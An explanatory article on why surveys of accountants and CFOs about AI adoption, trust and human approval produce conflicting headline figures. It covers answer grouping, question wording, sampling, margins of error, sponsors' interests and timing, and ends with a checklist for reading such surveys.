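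The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Where it allows such decisions, it often entitles the person to human intervention. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

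In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, proposed 12 practices for using AI at banks and other financial institutions. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the board accepts in its consultation that continuous human monitoring of AI agents' individual decisions becomes impractical as they multiply. It recommends adding AI that monitors other AI. The FRC also suggests having one language model review another's work, and notes that different models may have different biases. But if both models share a weakness, the second may approve the first's mistake, so a person would still need to test the pair with planted errors.

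## Why surveys on the same question give different answers

In the Medius survey, 90% of finance professionals reported a threshold for human approval, and 45% said their team often acts on AI recommendations without human intervention. If everyone answered both questions, at least 35% gave both answers.

These people's answers may be consistent. If the furniture maker requires approval for payments above £5,000, and 240 of the 300 payments in its next run are smaller, software can make those 240 alone while a person approves the other 60. The controller could then truthfully give both answers. A journalist could use the 90% to portray accountants as cautious or the 45% to portray them as reckless.

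Other differences between surveys come from how the pollsters grouped the answers, worded the questions and found the respondents.

### One set of answers, several headlines

Wakefield Research polled 100 CFOs at mid-sized US companies for Maximor in late September 2025. According to CFO Dive, 97% said human oversight is critical for accurate data when companies use AI in accounting. Only 14% completely trusted AI to deliver accurate data on its own.

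The 97% combines the about two-thirds of CFOs who called oversight extremely or very critical with another 30% who called it only somewhat critical, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A CFO who chose "somewhat" might be content for an accountant to check a small sample each month.

The trust question had five possible answers, and Accounting Today's *AI agents managing 25-75% of finance and accounting tasks for many CFOs* gives the share for each. They could support at least four headlines, all of them accurate:

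| Possible headline | Answers it counts |
|---|---|
| 14% of CFOs completely trust AI | Completely |
| 55% of CFOs mostly or completely trust AI | Completely, mostly |
| 88% of CFOs trust AI at least somewhat | Completely, mostly, somewhat |
| Every CFO trusts AI at least slightly | Completely, mostly, somewhat, slightly |

Maximor's announcement compared the strictest count of trust with a much looser count of support for oversight, which produced a gap of 83 points. Counting the top two answers to both questions gives 55% for trust and 67% for oversight, a gap of 12 points. Maximor calls its two figures "not a contradiction" in the announcement, which is reproduced in SMEStreet's *CFOs Set New Bar for Finance AI*. That is fair, since people can trust a tool and still want someone to check it.

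Accounting Today reports that 88% of respondents to the IDC survey for Caseware agreed "to at least some degree" that AI risks undermining professional judgement, but Caseware puts the figure at 36%. The two figures probably count different answers. Caseware gives the 36% straight after the share who "agree or strongly agree" that AI can enhance audit quality, so the 36% most likely counts the same two answers. The 88% would then include a weaker answer, such as "slightly agree". The questionnaire would settle this, but the public page for Caseware's *The IDC Future of Audit and Accounting in the AI Era* doesn't show the questions, and the full study is available only to people who register.

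If this explanation is right, 52% of respondents gave the weaker answer, making them the largest group, which neither headline figure reports separately. The typical respondent would then be mildly worried about professional judgement, a level of concern between what a reader might infer from the 36% and the 88%.

Caseware also counted the middle answer, "moderately", in opposite ways on two questions. For preparedness to retrain staff, it grouped "moderately" with "slightly" and "not at all", so 72% looked unprepared. For the risk of algorithmic bias, Caseware's *AI Is Reshaping Audit and Accounting* (2026) grouped "moderately" with "very" and "extremely", so 79% looked worried. Both choices make the problem look bigger. Thomson Reuters counted only the top answer on preparedness and reported that 7% were extremely prepared.

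Professional bodies' results can change in the same way. *Finance teams embrace AI amid growing accuracy fears* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that 93% of ACCA and CA ANZ's respondents had concerns about AI-generated insights. That figure includes the 26% of respondents who were only moderately concerned.

### Small changes in wording

Differences in wording could explain why 14% completely trust AI while 64% in the AccountsIQ survey, reported by Financial IT, were comfortable letting it act without approval. Comfort depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as on trust in the software's accuracy. A controller may expect software to mismatch a few bank transactions and be comfortable with that because someone can correct them the next day. The word "completely" also discourages agreement, since a careful accountant might hesitate to trust anyone completely.

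The word "always" has a similar effect in IDC's question about validating AI output, where 64% of all respondents chose it. Caseware's *AI takes hold at pace in Australian audit and accounting profession* (2026) reports that, in answer to the same question, 51% of Australian respondents said "always", 24% said only in high-risk areas, and 21% would let auditors use professional judgement to decide when to validate. From these figures, one could report that 96% want validation at least sometimes, or that 45% don't think it is always necessary.

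Even the word "AI" can go missing, as in the Arizent question about "technology" that Slack-Jorgensen reports under a headline about AI.

The wording of a question can change the answer, even in official statistics. The US Census Bureau used to ask companies whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began asking about "any of its business functions", according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). A furniture maker that used a chatbot for emails but no AI in its factory could have answered "no" to the old question and "yes" to the new one.

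Measured adoption rose from about 10% with the old question to about 18% with the new one. TechInformed reports that the Census Bureau considered the change large enough to start a new data series. Some of the increase was real, because adoption was growing quickly. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports growth of 68% in the year to September 2025. At that rate, two more months would have added about one percentage point, so most of the eight-point increase probably came from the new wording. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes European companies' apparent lead over American ones to the same kind of difference in wording.

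The word "agentic" makes survey results even harder to compare. In Wakefield's poll, 88% of CFOs used at least one agentic tool in accounting or finance. PYMNTS's *CFOs That Already Love Gen AI Are Most Ready for Agentic Applications* reports that, in research published the same month, only about 7% of CFOs at large US companies had deployed agentic AI in live finance work. Company size is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A CFO whose accounting software has a feature the vendor calls an "agent" could say yes to Wakefield without having put an agent in charge of any live process.

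### Who the answers describe

A survey can count companies or the people who work for them. Suppose one company with 1,000 employees uses AI, and nine companies with ten employees each don't. 10% of the companies use AI, but 92% of the employees work for a company that does.

Allen compares three American surveys that differ in this way. At the end of 2025, one found that about 18% of firms had adopted AI, and another found that 41% of workers used generative AI for work. The third, of senior leaders, produced an estimate that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. In finance, about 30% of firms and 63% of workers used AI, according to FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve Board Tracks U.S. AI Adoption Rates*.

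The Federal Reserve's explanations for the spread also include how much AI use people think is worth reporting, what respondents know about their own firm, and social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. A CFO may want to seem modern when asked about adoption and careful when asked about oversight, so the bias could inflate both figures.

Some surveys include only people who already use AI. ACCA did this in 2024, and Avalara's 2026 survey, which FM magazine describes, required recent experience with AI agents. That is reasonable for studying how companies supervise agents, but it leaves out anyone who rejected agents as too risky.

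Other surveys cover only one part of the market. WICPA's *Only 3% of finance leaders are skeptical of future AI payoffs* (2026) reports 97% adoption in a software company's survey of 102 finance leaders at investor-backed companies. Accounting Seed, which sells accounting software, surveyed just over 100 finance leaders at smaller businesses and found that only 12% of finance teams actively used AI. Timing may explain part of the difference, but companies under pressure from investors to be efficient are also more likely to try AI.

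In *The State of AI in Accounting 2026* (2026), a survey by Karbon, which sells software to accounting firms, 98% of respondents used AI. Unusually, Karbon warns that the firms it reaches are typically more progressive, and says that at least 48% of the 593 respondents used its own product.

### What the margin of error can tell you

Even a perfectly chosen sample can differ from the whole profession by chance. For a result from a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is:

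1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here *p* is the share who gave an answer and *n* is the number of people who answered the question. In Wakefield's survey of 100 CFOs, 14% completely trusted AI, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86/100), or about seven percentage points either way. If someone drew many such samples, about 95% would give a result within the margin of the true share.

| Result | People | Margin | Range |
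|---|---|---|---|
| Completely trust AI: 14% | 100 | ±7 points | 7–21% |
| Oversight extremely or very critical: 67% | 100 | ±9 points | 58–76% |
| Australians who said "always validate": 51% | About 102 | ±10 points | 41–61% |
| All IDC respondents who said "always validate": 64% | 1,005 | ±3 points | 61–67% |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. A large survey can therefore give poor estimates for its subgroups. The 22-point gap between American and Australian auditors on validation is too large to attribute to chance, because the margin of error for a difference between groups of those sizes is about 11 points.

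The PYMNTS figures are much less certain. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Agentic Trust Gap*, an earlier report in the series, surveyed only 60 CFOs. The later report appears to have had a sample of the same size. It found that nearly 7% had deployed agentic AI, 5% were running pilots and 8.3% would allow moderate autonomy, which would match four, three and five people out of 60. The formula above works badly for such small numbers, but a more suitable one gives a range of about 3% to 16% for deployment, still far below Wakefield's 88%.

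All these margins assume random sampling, which is rare in this field. Caseware describes IDC's respondents by country, seniority and size of firm, but not how IDC found them. (The size categories also overlap, so a firm with 300 employees fits both "101–500" and "250–499".)

Surveying more people doesn't correct for bias in who responds. Suppose 30% of finance departments use AI, and CFOs who use it are four times as likely to answer a survey about it. Users will then give about 63% of the answers. Surveying 10,000 CFOs instead of 100 would reduce the random error, but the estimate would still be about 63%.

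### Who paid for the survey

Maximor, which sells AI agents for finance, commissioned research that concluded CFOs want "intelligent escalation", where software handles routine work and refers exceptions to people. CFOtech UK's *US CFOs back AI for finance but insist on oversight* (2026) quotes a customer praising Maximor's product for doing this. A high figure for oversight therefore helps Maximor if oversight means reviewing exceptions. It would help less if CFOs wanted an accountant to check every transaction, which, according to the research, saves little time.

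Caseware benefits from findings that show both high adoption and high concern. If two-thirds of firms already have AI under way, the rest may feel they are falling behind, and auditors who worry about bias and security may prefer a specialist product to a general chatbot. After the findings, Caseware's chief executive describes the company's own "purpose-built AI".

Audit and consulting firms also have a commercial interest in what their surveys find. KPMG's *AI in finance report* (2026) concludes that the organisations moving fastest on AI are those that build in governance, controls and human oversight, and it uses the firm's own Trusted AI framework to interpret the results. BDO surveyed 210 senior finance leaders in the US, and 97% said they would pay more for an audit firm that uses advanced technology, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AI and the audit*. BDO would benefit from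 higher audit fees, and respondents did not have to commit to paying them.

Accountancy bodies have a professional interest in the results, though they don't sell AI software. ACCA and CA ANZ both educate accountants, and both chief executives called for more training when the bodies published their 2026 survey. ICAS, whose members earn their living from their judgement, headlined its study "AI can't replace human judgement in accounting". These bodies also have a duty to the public, so they might say the same even if it didn't help them.

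Studies by researchers who weren't trying to sell finance software also point to a general preference for oversight. German managers in Rost and Stephany's study wanted human review, and American workers in the study by Shao and colleagues often wanted more involvement than AI experts did. In the Bank of England's 2026 survey, very few firms gave agents high autonomy.

The highest adoption figures have much less independent support. Research teams at the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University asked nearly 6,000 executives in four countries the same questions. They found that 69% of businesses used AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, compared with 97% and 98% in the software companies' surveys. However, the independent survey covered whole businesses, not just finance teams.

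Sponsorship can't explain every difference. Deloitte's *Q2 2026 CFO Signals Survey* (2026) reports that 44% of CFOs used AI for financial planning and budgeting, while KPMG's figure for financial planning that spring was 76%. The two firms sell similar services, so they have similar reasons to report high adoption. KPMG's sample is a more likely explanation, because it leaned towards technology and financial services companies.

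The CFO Survey, a quarterly panel that the Atlanta and Richmond Feds run with Duke University, would be a good model for a question about oversight. The Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026) used the panel to ask about AI and jobs, and it gives the survey dates, the number of responses (603) and the source of the extra respondents. Asking the same panel one question about human approval every year would be more useful than another poll of 100 CFOs.

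### Old answers and new models

Wakefield polled CFOs in September 2025, Karbon surveyed accountants in October, and IDC surveyed auditors in December, so none of the respondents had used the models of late 2026. Better models could make accountants less interested in checking AI output, or more interested if companies use the models for riskier work. Finding out which is happening requires asking similar people the same question again.

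Comparing answers to different questions can suggest a false trend. In ACCA's *The Smart Alliance* (2024), about half of respondents considered their AI risk controls sufficient or fully adequate. In ACCA and CA ANZ's 2026 survey, only 9% felt well prepared for insights nobody can verify. The 2024 survey asked leaders who already used AI about their controls in general, whereas the 2026 survey asked a broader group about one difficult problem, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that confidence fell.

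Karbon has asked accountants how they feel about AI for three years running. Its latest report emphasises a rise in scepticism, but the longer series shows little overall change:

| Karbon's respondents | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who are sceptical or scared | 18% | 11% | 18% |
| Firm leaders who are sceptical or scared | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| Staff who are excited | 26% | 40% | 40% |
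| Firm leaders who are excited | 41% | 63% | 58% |

About a third of the 593 people in the latest survey, nearly 200, were staff. If the previous survey included a similar number, chance alone could produce a change of almost seven points, so the rise from 11% to 18% is only just large enough to suggest a real change.

Answers to other repeated questions suggest growing enthusiasm. The share of BDO's respondents who place more trust in audit firms that use advanced technology rose 18 percentage points in a year, to 81%. Thomson Reuters reports that AI was the top technology investment priority for 35% of respondents in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 57% in 2026. PYMNTS (2026) reports that the average number of drawbacks CFOs saw in generative AI fell sharply in the second half of 2025.

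But none of these questions is about whether a person should approve AI's work. An accountant can become more excited about AI every year and still want to read every entry before it reaches the ledger, so the repeated surveys can't show whether demand for oversight is rising or falling.

### A checklist for reading a survey

- **Answers:** Find the share for each possible answer, especially the middle one, before trusting a combined figure.
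- **Question:** Read the exact wording. Look for "always", "completely" and "technology", and for whether the question names a task.
- **People:** Check who could take part, and whether the percentage describes companies, employees or only people who already use AI.
- **Numbers:** Work out the margin of error for the group in the headline, and treat it as a minimum if the sample wasn't random.
- **Money:** Find out what the sponsor sells, then look for a similar result from someone who doesn't sell it.
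- **Date:** Use the date when people answered, not the date of the press release. Accept a trend only if similar people answered the same question.
- **Behaviour:** Treat answers about checking as opinions, because people don't always check as much as they think they should.
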